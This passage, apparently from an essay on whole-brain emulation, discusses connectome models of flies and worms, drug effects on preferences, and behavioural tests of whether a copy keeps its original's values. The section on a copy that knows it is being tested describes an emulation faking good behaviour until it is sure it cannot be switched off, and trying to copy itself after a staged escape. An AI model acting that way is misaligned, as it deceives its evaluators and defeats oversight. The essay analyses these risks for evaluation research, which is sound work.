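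The model's response to bitter tastes also depended on a guess about the effect of glutamate, which excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. Nobody can yet predict which it will do for every neuron in a brain, so Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, even though the connections and synapse counts were the same.

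About 7 per cent of the fly's neurons release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, a related neuromodulator, and the model treats all of these as ordinary excitatory cells. This may explain some of its failures. The model does not reproduce the finding that living flies need a cell type called Usnea to feed on sugar. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that the model omits. Flies need a particular gene to process neuropeptides, and when the researchers blocked it only in Usnea cells, feeding fell just as it did when they silenced the cells entirely.

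### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this kind of model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only a wiring graph, synapse counts, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the simple rule for firing. Shiu and colleagues had published the same percentage before Shiu moved to Eon, but theirs was for individual cells and taste responses, not for a fly's behavior in a simulated world. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more cautiously as a work in progress. The project showed that activity in such a model can move a virtual body, but its listed components included no new information about synapses, neuromodulators or hunger.

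On 3 September, Google Research and the research campus HHMI Janelia published a better map, which covers the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections, according to *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, a report from the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace signals from the senses to the neurons that control movement. Comparing the map with the earlier female one, the scientists found 262 cell types that only one sex has, and 114 that both sexes have but that connect differently.

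Within days, programmers had connected the male fly's wiring to video games. One developer fed the brightness and colours of *Doom* to the fly's visual neurons and decided which cells' activity would count as moving, turning or shooting. To test whether the network could learn, he also used two dopamine-releasing cells to signal damage in the game.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the Beat Saber video, in which a fly seems to play a rhythm game, had said that the system was overtrained on one track and did not generalize to others. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point". Mineault also listed what the connectome leaves out, including the exact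 strength and delay of each synapse and each cell's electrical properties.

He also observes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex learning determines much more. This matters more for copying people than the games do. A fly's dislike of bitter food is largely the same in every fly, so a general model can reproduce it. Nora's loyalty to Tom came from her own past, so nobody could reconstruct it by studying other people.

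### How a worm reverses its preference for salt

Even in a simple animal, experience can reverse a preference through changes that a wiring map does not show. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Nobody can tell from the map alone whether a particular worm will crawl towards more salt or less, because this depends on how salty its last feeding ground was.

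Hiroki, Yoshitane and colleagues (2022), in *Molecular encoding and synaptic decoding of context during salt chemotaxis*, worked out how. They kept worms with food for about six hours at one of three salt concentrations, 25, 50 or 100 millimolar, and then put them down at the 50-millimolar point of a plate on which the salt varied from place to place. The worms tended to crawl towards the concentration they had come from. The mechanism runs from a salt-sensing neuron called ASER to a neuron called AIB, which makes the worm change direction:

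1. ASER responds when the salt around the worm falls. If the worm has just come from somewhere saltier, an enzyme inside ASER called PKC-1 becomes more active.
2. The active enzyme leads to the attachment of a phosphate group to one site on a protein called syntaxin, and ASER then releases more glutamate even when it is at rest.
3. AIB has two kinds of glutamate receptor. The inhibitory kind responds to small amounts of glutamate, and the excitatory kind only to larger ones.
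4. When the resting level of glutamate is low, a further fall in salt releases just enough to act on the inhibitory receptors. AIB goes quiet, and the worm carries on towards less salt.
5. When the resting level is high, the inhibitory receptors are already saturated or have stopped responding. The extra glutamate therefore acts on the excitatory receptors, AIB fires, and the worm turns back towards more salt.

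So the same connection between the same two neurons can have opposite effects. To test this, the researchers altered syntaxin so that the site could no longer take a phosphate. These worms had a strong bias towards low salt, and a fall in salt inhibited their AIB neurons instead of exciting them. The researchers also removed AIB neurons from worms and applied glutamate directly to the cells. A 2-millimolar dose inhibited the cells, but excited them if they had already been in 0.5-millimolar glutamate.

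This explanation is incomplete. ASER also releases neuropeptides that help to guide the worm, and neurons other than AIB also receive its signals. The explanation covers how worms turn around when they are heading the wrong way, but worms also curve gradually towards the salt concentration they prefer. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* describes the circuit mechanism that reverses this curving as still unclear. Still, the direct tests on AIB are strong evidence that a preference can reverse without new wiring.

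Other layers also affect the worm's response to salt. In *Plasticity in gustatory and nociceptive neurons controls decision making in C. elegans*, worms that had spent 15 minutes in concentrated salt avoided it afterwards. The researchers reproduced this in a computer model by making the synapses of a neuron that detects harmful stimuli stronger than those of the salt-sensing neurons. *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* reports an electrical example. Worms with a mutation in a membrane channel backed away less often than normal worms when the salt around them suddenly rose, and their AIB neurons failed to respond. Putting the normal gene back into ASER alone restored the reversals.

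An emulation team might be able to capture details like these from preserved tissue, without recording Nora's neurons while they are active. A phosphate group on a protein is a physical structure, so a sufficiently detailed scan might record it. But electron microscopy, which produced nearly every existing connectome, captures very little molecular information. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, can also label particular proteins, but the team would have to decide in advance which ones.

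### Different settings with the same result

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder explain in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) why a connectome does not determine behaviour. A single wiring diagram contains many possible circuits, and neuromodulators change which of them are active. The diagram therefore only limits the range of things an animal could do. Shiu and colleagues accept the same limit for their model of the fly brain, writing that connectivity "constrains, but does not dictate" how a circuit works.

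A copy may not need to match every synaptic strength and electrical property exactly. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that produces the rhythm moving food through a lobster's stomach. Each version had a different combination of synaptic strengths and electrical properties, yet very different combinations produced almost identical rhythms. A weaker synapse, for example, could offset a more excitable cell.

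This helps the case for copying because it suggests that a brain can tolerate some errors, as long as other parts compensate for them. But an engineer who adjusts a model until its output matches Nora's may settle on a combination of settings that isn't hers. The model could match her while conditions stay the same but respond differently to a new drug, a fever or a year of isolation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings of activity often aren't enough to determine a model's settings, and they recommend experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure the effect. Scientists can do this in a fly, but Nora probably wouldn't agree to it for her whole brain.

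### Drugs that change what people want

In people, the clearest evidence that chemistry can shift preferences comes from medicines. Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act on dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

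Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and they tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gamble anyway. However, the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which makes the drug much more likely to be responsible. The study did not test memory or skill, but a patient who starts to gamble while taking an agonist still remembers his family and his bank balance, and he can usually move better because the drug relieves the stiffness and slowness his disease causes.

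A drug taken for years might also alter synapses, so these patients cannot show that chemistry alone changed their preferences. A single dose is better evidence because it has much less time to change the brain's structure. Crockett and colleagues, in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), gave healthy volunteers 30 milligrams of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. They compared it with a placebo and with a drug that acts mainly on noradrenaline, another neuromodulator. After citalopram, volunteers were more likely to call it forbidden to harm one person to save several, but only when the story made the harm emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man to his death.

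The volunteers also played a game in which another player offered them a share of some money. If they refused, neither player got anything. Citalopram made them less likely to refuse unfair offers. The researchers interpret both results as signs of a stronger aversion to harming others, since refusing an offer costs the other player money. In both tasks, the same dose had a larger effect on people who scored high on empathy.

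Neither drug replaced one set of values with another. More than four-fifths of the patients on agonists had none of the four compulsions, and citalopram changed how often volunteers gave certain answers but not how they understood the question. But tendencies of this size can decide a close case. A copy of Nora with slightly more active dopamine signalling could remember every word of her promise to Tom and still find the publisher's money harder to refuse than she would.

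Nora's serotonin and dopamine levels vary over the day and with sleep and illness, and people don't normally think she loses her values when they do. An error in the copy no bigger than this variation would do little harm on any one occasion. But it could push every decision the same way for as long as the program ran, whereas Nora's levels shift in both directions and her body corrects them.

### Signals from the body

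A hungry fly and a sated fly can have the same wiring but respond differently to the same drop of sugar. According to Shiu and colleagues, hunger acts mainly on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they connect to, while thirst adjusts its water-sensing neurons. Their simulation doesn't include hunger or thirst. Before testing its predictions about water on living flies, they dehydrated the flies for three hours in a sealed chamber. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what the simulation would have to do to match a fly that had just drunk.

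The worm depends on its body's chemistry in a similar way. *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference* describes how worms learn in about 90 minutes to seek out a salt concentration they have experienced with food. Signalling related to the hormone insulin causes part of the change at the synapses of ASER.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* treated whether to include hunger as an ethical decision, but the choice also affects how the copied neurons work. Without hunger signals, some neurons would receive no input from a stomach or bloodstream, which never happens in a living person. The engineers would need to simulate a body, or at least the signals it would send to the brain, and decide how hungry, rested and healthy that body should be.

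Errors in the signals a copied brain receives from the body may be easier to repair than errors in the copy of the brain itself. If the scan captured how Nora's neurons respond to hunger but the hunger signals were missing, her dispositions would still be present without showing, and the engineers could supply the signals later. If the scan missed her dopamine receptors, the engineers would have nothing in the program to recover them from.

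### What scientists can record from a mouse or a human

Scientists are a long way from scanning any of these layers in a whole human brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

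Progress in mapping has nevertheless been fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a map of the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion to check by hand. Asimov Press argues that expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software could now cut this to about five years and $100 million. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At a resolution of ten nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 times as much.

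Recording what neurons do is harder than imaging their structure. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and image it over years, but they have to record activity while the owner is alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The most anyone has recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and in humans researchers can record only from tiny areas during medical treatment. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of large brains will capture only a limited share of individual cells for the foreseeable future, and that scientists will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules.

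Some simulations are much larger than these scans, but they do not copy any individual's brain. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, for about five minutes of biological time. The simulation ran at a 120th of normal speed on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders took the biological details from databases, so it could not have the preferences of any particular mouse.

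If scientists have to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, they will derive the rules from other brains. Suppose a team has Nora's complete connectome but no measurements of her dopamine system, so it uses average measurements from other people instead. The copy would have her memories and an average person's attraction to money. Everyone who knew her would recognize it, but it could still misrepresent her attitude to money, which is her most unusual trait.

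### What neuroscientists think preserved structure contains

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists whether a brain's structure is enough to recover its long-term memories. Seventy per cent agreed that such memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than finer molecular details. This belief is common partly because most experiments support it. However, in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) judged that the evidence was not yet conclusive.

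The neuroscientists agreed much less about whether anyone could read a memory from structure. Forty-six per cent thought it would be possible in principle to extract at least one specific memory from a perfect static snapshot that included every biomolecule, and 32 per cent did not. Participants also estimated the chance that a brain preserved with chemicals and cold, under ideal conditions, would retain enough information to decode some memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the estimates clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so few participants may have held a view near the median.

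The median participant gave a 40 per cent chance that scientists could in theory build an accurate emulation from a preserved brain plus recordings from *other* members of the species. The median was 62 per cent with recordings from the same individual's brain cells. The difference suggests that many neuroscientists expect structure and general knowledge of the species to miss something about the individual. The median estimate for the first human emulation was around 2125.

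The results from Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues may not represent the field, because only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists they contacted took part. Participants who described themselves as memory experts were not clearly more or less optimistic than the others about decoding memories.

The researchers who ran the survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original's, so a copy of Nora that recited her promise to Tom and then sent his novel to a publisher would not qualify. But they framed their questions about emulation in terms of memory and did not ask separately about values, including whether values would be harder to preserve than memories. A neuroscientist could consistently think that preserved structure holds all of Nora's memories but only some of what makes her keep her word.

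Evidence from surgery gives more reason for hope about copying values than the drug evidence does. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that electrical activity in the brain stops, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that long-term memories survive this. These patients generally wake up recognizably themselves, so whatever sets their usual levels of dopamine and serotonin probably survives too, in their cells and connections. A copy that included these mechanisms might return to Nora's normal chemistry without anyone having measured it. Scientists do not yet know how much of these mechanisms they would have to scan, and some are outside the brain.

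### A capable copy with altered preferences

If preferences depend partly on settings that current scans miss, a copy might be intelligent and recognizable but want different things from its original. Worms with altered syntaxin come close to an example. They could sense salt and steer by it, but headed towards less salt when normal worms did not. Similarly, a dopamine agonist can cause compulsive gambling in a patient whose memory is good and whose movement has improved.

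The simulated fly brain provides another example. To check how much their results depended on the tuned number, Shiu and colleagues reduced the effect of every synapse by 30 per cent and increased the sensory input to compensate. About 90 per cent of the model's predictions stayed the same, and its overall accuracy fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, but the taste of water became much less able to trigger feeding. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that the model had lost much of one particular appetite.

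A supporter of copying can reply that serious errors would usually cause visible damage as well, because brains use the same chemicals for many purposes. Dopamine is involved in movement as well as reward, so a copy with a badly wrong dopamine system might be unable to walk across a room. The worms with altered syntaxin crawled a little more slowly than normal ones. When Shiu and colleagues reversed their assumption about glutamate, the model lost its aversion to bitter tastes, but it also made more errors elsewhere. Its false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 per cent among the cell types they activated one by one. An engineer who saw an increase like that would know something was wrong without testing the model's response to tastes.

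This reply works well for large or random errors. If a faulty scan scrambled a tenth of Nora's synapses, her copy would probably lose words, faces and balance along with its loyalty, and nobody would put it in charge. The reply is weaker for a small error that pushes one system in one direction, as the drugs do. The patients on agonists show that a change in dopamine signalling can improve movement while worsening self-control, so a copy could do well on movement tests and still have impaired self-control.

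The way engineers would build a copy makes the problem worse. If an early version slurred its speech or could not recognize Nora's mother, they would notice and adjust the settings until it could speak clearly and recognize her. Nothing would prompt them to correct a slightly greater attraction to money. Prinz and colleagues' simulations suggest that many different settings might give the right speech and memory, and the adjustments would not favour those that also gave Nora's loyalty. By the time the copy seemed healthy, the engineers would have removed most of the faults that could have warned them about its preferences, so they would need to test those preferences directly.

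## Testing by behaviour whether the copy has the original's values

Engineers could test the copy's preferences by giving Nora and the copy the same choices and counting how often they agree. Even an exact copy would sometimes disagree with her, because people don't always choose the same way when given the same choice twice.

### How much agreement to expect

Suppose that whenever someone asks Nora whether a student may put one chapter of Tom's novel online, she says no with probability 0.9. If someone asks her on two separate days, and her first answer doesn't influence her second, the chance that the answers match is

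$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

An exact copy also says no with probability 0.9, so it too matches Nora's answer 82 per cent of the time. The rate at which a person gives the same answer when asked again later is her *test–retest agreement*, and a fair score for the copy divides by it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{how often the copy agrees with the original}}{\text{how often the original agrees with herself}}.$$

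A copy that scores 1 agrees with Nora as often as she agrees with herself. A higher score doesn't mean a better copy. A program that always said no would match Nora 90 per cent of the time and score 1.10 without reproducing her occasional doubts. Testers could catch this by checking how often the copy changes its answer to the same question.

### Simulations of a thousand people

Nobody can yet score a human emulation this way, but researchers have applied the same measure to language models that imitate particular people. The best-known example is a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and later revised as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They built their simulations from interviews rather than brain scans.

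An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test and several games played for real money, and repeated them all two weeks later. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the original study's model matched participants' survey answers 86 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

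The revised study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tried simulations built from survey answers. The table gives its results on 150 survey questions. The last column divides each figure by the participants' own figure of 79.5 per cent.

| Source of the predicted answers | Agreement with the person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
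| Simulation from age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Most of the 0.92 score reflects what the participants have in common, because a program that knew nothing about the individual would score 0.75 by giving everyone the most common answer. Most of what people had said about their lives also made little difference to how well the simulations did on the survey. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview at random, agreement fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

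The games came closer to testing values, because players could keep money or share it. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the simulations with the most information had an average error of 0.29. Assuming that everyone played like the average participant gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

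A brain copy should preserve whatever produces a person's choices as well as their opinions, so this failure is not evidence against emulation. But it does mean that a copy of Nora could score well on a questionnaire about honesty and still act dishonestly when it had something to lose. Testers would need to offer it choices in which it would actually lose something by being honest.

### Telling one person from another

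Other researchers have asked whether such simulations, often called digital twins, capture what is distinctive about a person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, each built from that person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers 87 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 new studies of twins built from this kind of information, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. Their average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that had only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it simulated averaged only 0.20.

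Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic twin might predict 3 for both, and a detailed twin might predict 3 and 5. Both kinds of twin are off by one point each time, but only the detailed twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. A copy of Nora could likewise be right that she cares more about promises than her brother does, and wrong about how much money would tempt her.

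The correlations were also lower on questions where one answer makes a better impression than another, and the twins seemed more inclined than their owners to give that answer. This is a particular problem for a test of values, since many questions about values have an answer that makes a better impression.

Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people they stand for would leave the averages unchanged. In their tests, digital twins often reproduced the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which individuals differed from it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that low average error on personality questionnaires is not by itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

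The newest results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the person they imitated 73 per cent of the time, and with a generic simulation given no information about the person 64 per cent of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts were closer to the generic one. So more information about a person can help, at least with survey answers.

The engineers in the previous section who used average dopamine measurements would have a similar problem. Their copy would pass most tests because it would behave like a normal person, and Nora is normal in most respects. A useful check would be to score copies of other people against Nora's answers as well. If her neighbour's copy scored 0.85 and her own scored 0.93, only the 0.08 difference would be evidence that the scan had captured Nora in particular.

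### Knowing which choices to offer

An invented example shows how a real difference in values can escape a test. Suppose a person can take a gain $g$ at a cost $h$ to someone else, and does so with probability

$$P(\text{take}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(g - wh)}}.$$

The weight $w$ is how heavily the person counts someone else's loss against her own gain. The original has $w = 1.5$. A small copying error, such as a fault in the copy's dopamine system, has left the copy with $w = 1.2$.

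A tester first offers a gain of 1 at a cost of 4 to someone else. For the original, $g - wh = 1 - 6 = -5$, so she takes the gain with probability $1/(1 + e^{10})$, or about 0.00005. For the copy, $g - wh = 1 - 4.8 = -3.8$, and the probability is about 0.0005. The copy is about ten times as likely to take the gain, but both almost always refuse. The chance that the copy refuses $n$ times in a row is $(1 - 0.0005)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

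$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0005)} \approx 6{,}000.$$

The tester therefore needs about 6,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the copy take the gain at least once. A single lapse would not prove that the copy's values differ from the original's, since the original has about a 24 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in that many trials.

If the tester raises the gain to 5 and leaves the cost at 4, the original takes the option with probability 0.12 and the copy with probability 0.60. In 30 trials each, the original would take it about four times and the copy about eighteen. A tester who treated ten or more acceptances as the sign of a faulty copy would misjudge each of them less than once in 500 attempts.

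Raising the gain much further would hide the difference again, because the original and the copy would both take it almost every time. When the cost is 4, the original is equally likely to take or refuse a gain of 6, and the copy a gain of 4.8. Only gains near those values distinguish the two quickly.

A tester who knew the formula could choose a good test immediately. One who suspected only that harm to others mattered could raise the gain step by step until the original or the copy began to waver. But a tester who had never thought of harm to others would have no reason to vary it.

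Nora's choices presumably depend on many more than two considerations. If there were only thirty, each either present or absent, there would be more than a billion combinations to try. A tester must therefore know which cases to try, and can't learn this from values nobody has stated. So although copying avoids having to write Nora's values down, whoever writes the test faces the same difficulty.

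The size of the stakes matters too:

| Gain to oneself | Cost to someone else | Original takes it | Copy takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 45% | 51% |
| 5 | 4 | 12% | 60% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.0000002% | 98% |

The ratio of gain to cost is the same in every row, but the original and the copy are hard to tell apart at low stakes and do opposite things at high stakes. This depends on the formula's assumption that a person's indecision does not grow with the stakes. If that assumption holds, a laboratory test using small sums could miss an error that would matter enormously once the copy controlled something large.

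### Running the same moment again

A living person's answers to 6,000 offers would not be independent, because she would remember earlier offers, get bored and begin to guess what the experiment was about. With an emulation, testers can save its complete state, present one offer, record the choice and restore the saved state, so the copy meets every offer for the first time. If the program would respond identically each time, the testers can vary something unimportant, such as the random numbers that stand in for noise in Nora's neurons. The proportion of runs in which the copy refuses then directly estimates one probability in its policy, $\pi(\text{refuse} \mid h)$.

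Testers could also change a single detail between runs. In the experiments by Cushman and colleagues, the same person read both Evan's and Dennis's stories, and might have tried to answer the later one consistently with the earlier. Testers could restart a copy so that it read each story without having read the other. An interviewer who feared that his questions were pushing the copy towards an answer, as Royzman's students said had happened to them, could restart it and ask the questions in a different order.

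Researchers already do something similar with language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports 129,156 judgements by four models on everyday moral dilemmas. Repeating a dilemma unchanged produced a different judgement from the same model 4 to 13 per cent of the time. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5 per cent of the judgements, which is within that range. Telling the same events from another point of view reversed 24.3 per cent, so the point of view probably affected the judgements.

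If the judgements of Nora's copy also depended on who was telling the story, the copy might be faulty, or Nora's own judgements might depend on the teller too. To find out, the testers would need to know how Nora responds to each version, but they cannot restart her between versions.

The testers can run the copy repeatedly and learn that it refuses an offer in 60 per cent of runs, but Nora can respond to the offer freshly only once, and either answer would be consistent with that rate. They can partly make up for this by asking many different questions. If the copy says no to each of a hundred questions in 60 per cent of runs, Nora should say no to about sixty of them. However, a copy that is too strict about money and too lax about promises could still pass this test, since the two errors might cancel out.

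Nora would have to answer these questions after the scan. If she answered them before it, the copy would remember her answers and could repeat them.

### When the copy knows it is being tested

A copy of Nora would remember volunteering for the scan and would expect tests. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) compare an imaginary emulation called Emma to a prisoner, who has good reason to follow the prison's rules without sharing its aims. If Emma wants to be released, she has a reason to behave well until she is. Nora's copy might pass a test because it is as loyal as Nora, or because it knows what a loyal person would do. The patient EVR could describe suitable conduct perfectly well but did not follow it.

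Most people behave a little better when someone is watching, and an exact copy of Nora would too, even if it weren't scheming. The test would then show how Nora behaves when she is observed, which the engineers could already have learned by asking her friends.

Restarting the copy from the same state each time helps the testers somewhat, because it can't learn from earlier runs which situations are tests. The testers can try one scenario after another until they find one it believes. But if the copy starts every run having already decided to behave well until it sees proof that nobody can switch it off, it will behave well in all 6,000 runs that lack such proof, and those runs will reveal no more about that decision than a single run would.

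Testers could fake evidence that the copy is no longer being tested. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that makes Emma often tricks her into thinking she has escaped, then watches whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. They also note that a company could keep a released emulation behaving well by leaving it unsure whether it was still being tested. In the terms of the second section, this uncertainty would mask a bad disposition without removing it, and would stop working once the emulation was certain the tests were over.

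### Nobody to compare the copy with

Some scanning methods require a dead brain, which would leave the testers no original to question. They would have Nora's letters and bank records, and her friends' opinions of what she would have done. These are good evidence of how she treated people who could notice, but little evidence of what she would do with Tom's novel if she were certain that nobody could find out, as a copy might become.

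If Nora is alive, she and the copy both start to change on the day of the scan. Suppose they agree that day on a long list of yes-or-no questions. Over the next year each of them independently changes one answer in five. Nora now agrees with her earlier self on 80 per cent of the questions, and so does the copy. They agree with each other only where both have kept their answer or both have changed it, which is

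$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

Dividing 0.68 by Nora's own 0.80 gives a score of 0.85. This score makes the copy seem faulty, although it was perfect on the day of the scan and has changed no faster than she has. After a delay, the fair comparison is with the agreement between two people who began alike and then lived apart, which can't be measured in any living person.

Starting several copies from the same scan could help the testers estimate ordinary drift. They could give each copy a different year of experiences and see how far the copies' answers spread. If Nora's answers fell within the spread, ordinary drift might explain the disagreement. If they fell outside it, either the scan was wrong or life as a program had changed all the copies in the same direction. The experiment could not show which, because Nora cannot spend a year as a program.

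Some questions have no reference answer even on the first day. Nora has never had the chance to make a thousand copies of herself, or to read every message in a city. The testers can ask her what she would do, but her answer would only be a prediction, and people are poor at predicting and reporting their own conduct. Most of the professors who claimed to answer every student email did not answer all three that researchers sent them. If Nora says she would refuse such power and her copy accepts it, she may have been wrong about herself.

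### What the tests may do to the copy

Few people would think it right to put a human being through the tests that would reveal most about a copy. In Bradley and Saad's story, the emulation starts as a composite of thousands of people's brain scans rather than a copy of one person. The company testing her puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and alters her mind and erases her memory when they do not. She and her copies together spend billions of subjective years in testing.

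Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her. It brainwashes her by manipulating her beliefs and goals, and stunts her by limiting her abilities. A team that only wanted to check a copy of Nora could avoid both. Deception, surveillance, confinement, suffering and destruction are much harder to avoid. A team that ends a run and deletes its state may have destroyed a person who had existed for ten minutes. Deletion differs from the amnesia that some anaesthetics cause, because a patient wakes up afterwards, whereas nothing of the deleted copy continues from the point where the run stopped.

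All of this depends on whether an emulation can be harmed. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. An emulation with Nora's memories and fears would seem to qualify, though they do not claim to know that it can be harmed. They also argue that a company can't justify destroying an emulation by the need to protect the public, since the company knowingly created the danger. They leave open whether anyone could ever align an emulation ethically.

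Nora could consent before the scan, even to deception, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. Her copy would remember consenting, but it might still change its mind on learning that it was the one about to be erased. Nora might do the same in its place. If the team took the copy's objection as a sign of faulty copying and adjusted the copy's settings until it stopped objecting, they would be brainwashing it and probably making it less like her.

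In the invented example, a well-chosen offer exposed the faulty copy in about 30 runs, while a badly chosen one needed about 6,000 runs for a good chance of seeing a single lapse. If every run may create and destroy a person, not knowing which cases to try is a moral problem as well as a scientific one.

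## Whether the copy's values could be read from its behaviour or its neurons

With unlimited time, the testers could run Nora's copy through every history it could meet and learn its whole policy π, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. They could then predict its behaviour as well as possible, but they still could not work out from π alone what the copy wants.

### Losing to a child at chess

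Nora plays chess well, but she loses to Elsie, her neighbour's seven-year-old daughter, after leaving her queen where Elsie can take it. Her moves would be the same whether she wanted to win and overlooked the threat or wanted Elsie to win and gave the queen away on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function*, written R, scores outcomes by how much she wants them. A *planner*, written p, turns a reward function into behaviour, including her mistakes and habits. A pair (p, R) fits her policy if

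$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A careless planner with a reward for winning could explain the moves in the Sunday game, and so could a skilful planner with a reward for Elsie's pleasure. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this for a policy π, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Watching more games wouldn't settle what Nora wants. If she beats every adult at her club and loses only to children, she may be letting the children win, as most people would conclude, or she may always want to win but be unable to concentrate when a child is fidgeting opposite her. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is one more action that π already includes. To believe her answer, the testers must assume that she knows why she lost and is willing to say. Many of the people Hall and colleagues stopped in a park sincerely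 explained opinions they had never reported.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The proofs cover policies without chance, so π here gives a single action after each history.

| Planner | Reward function | Nora at the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what π does, 0 for anything else | She plays perfectly, and all she wants is to make the very moves she makes |
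| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and moves the pieces by rote |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what π does, 0 for anything else | She hates each of her moves and always picks the one she hates most |

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

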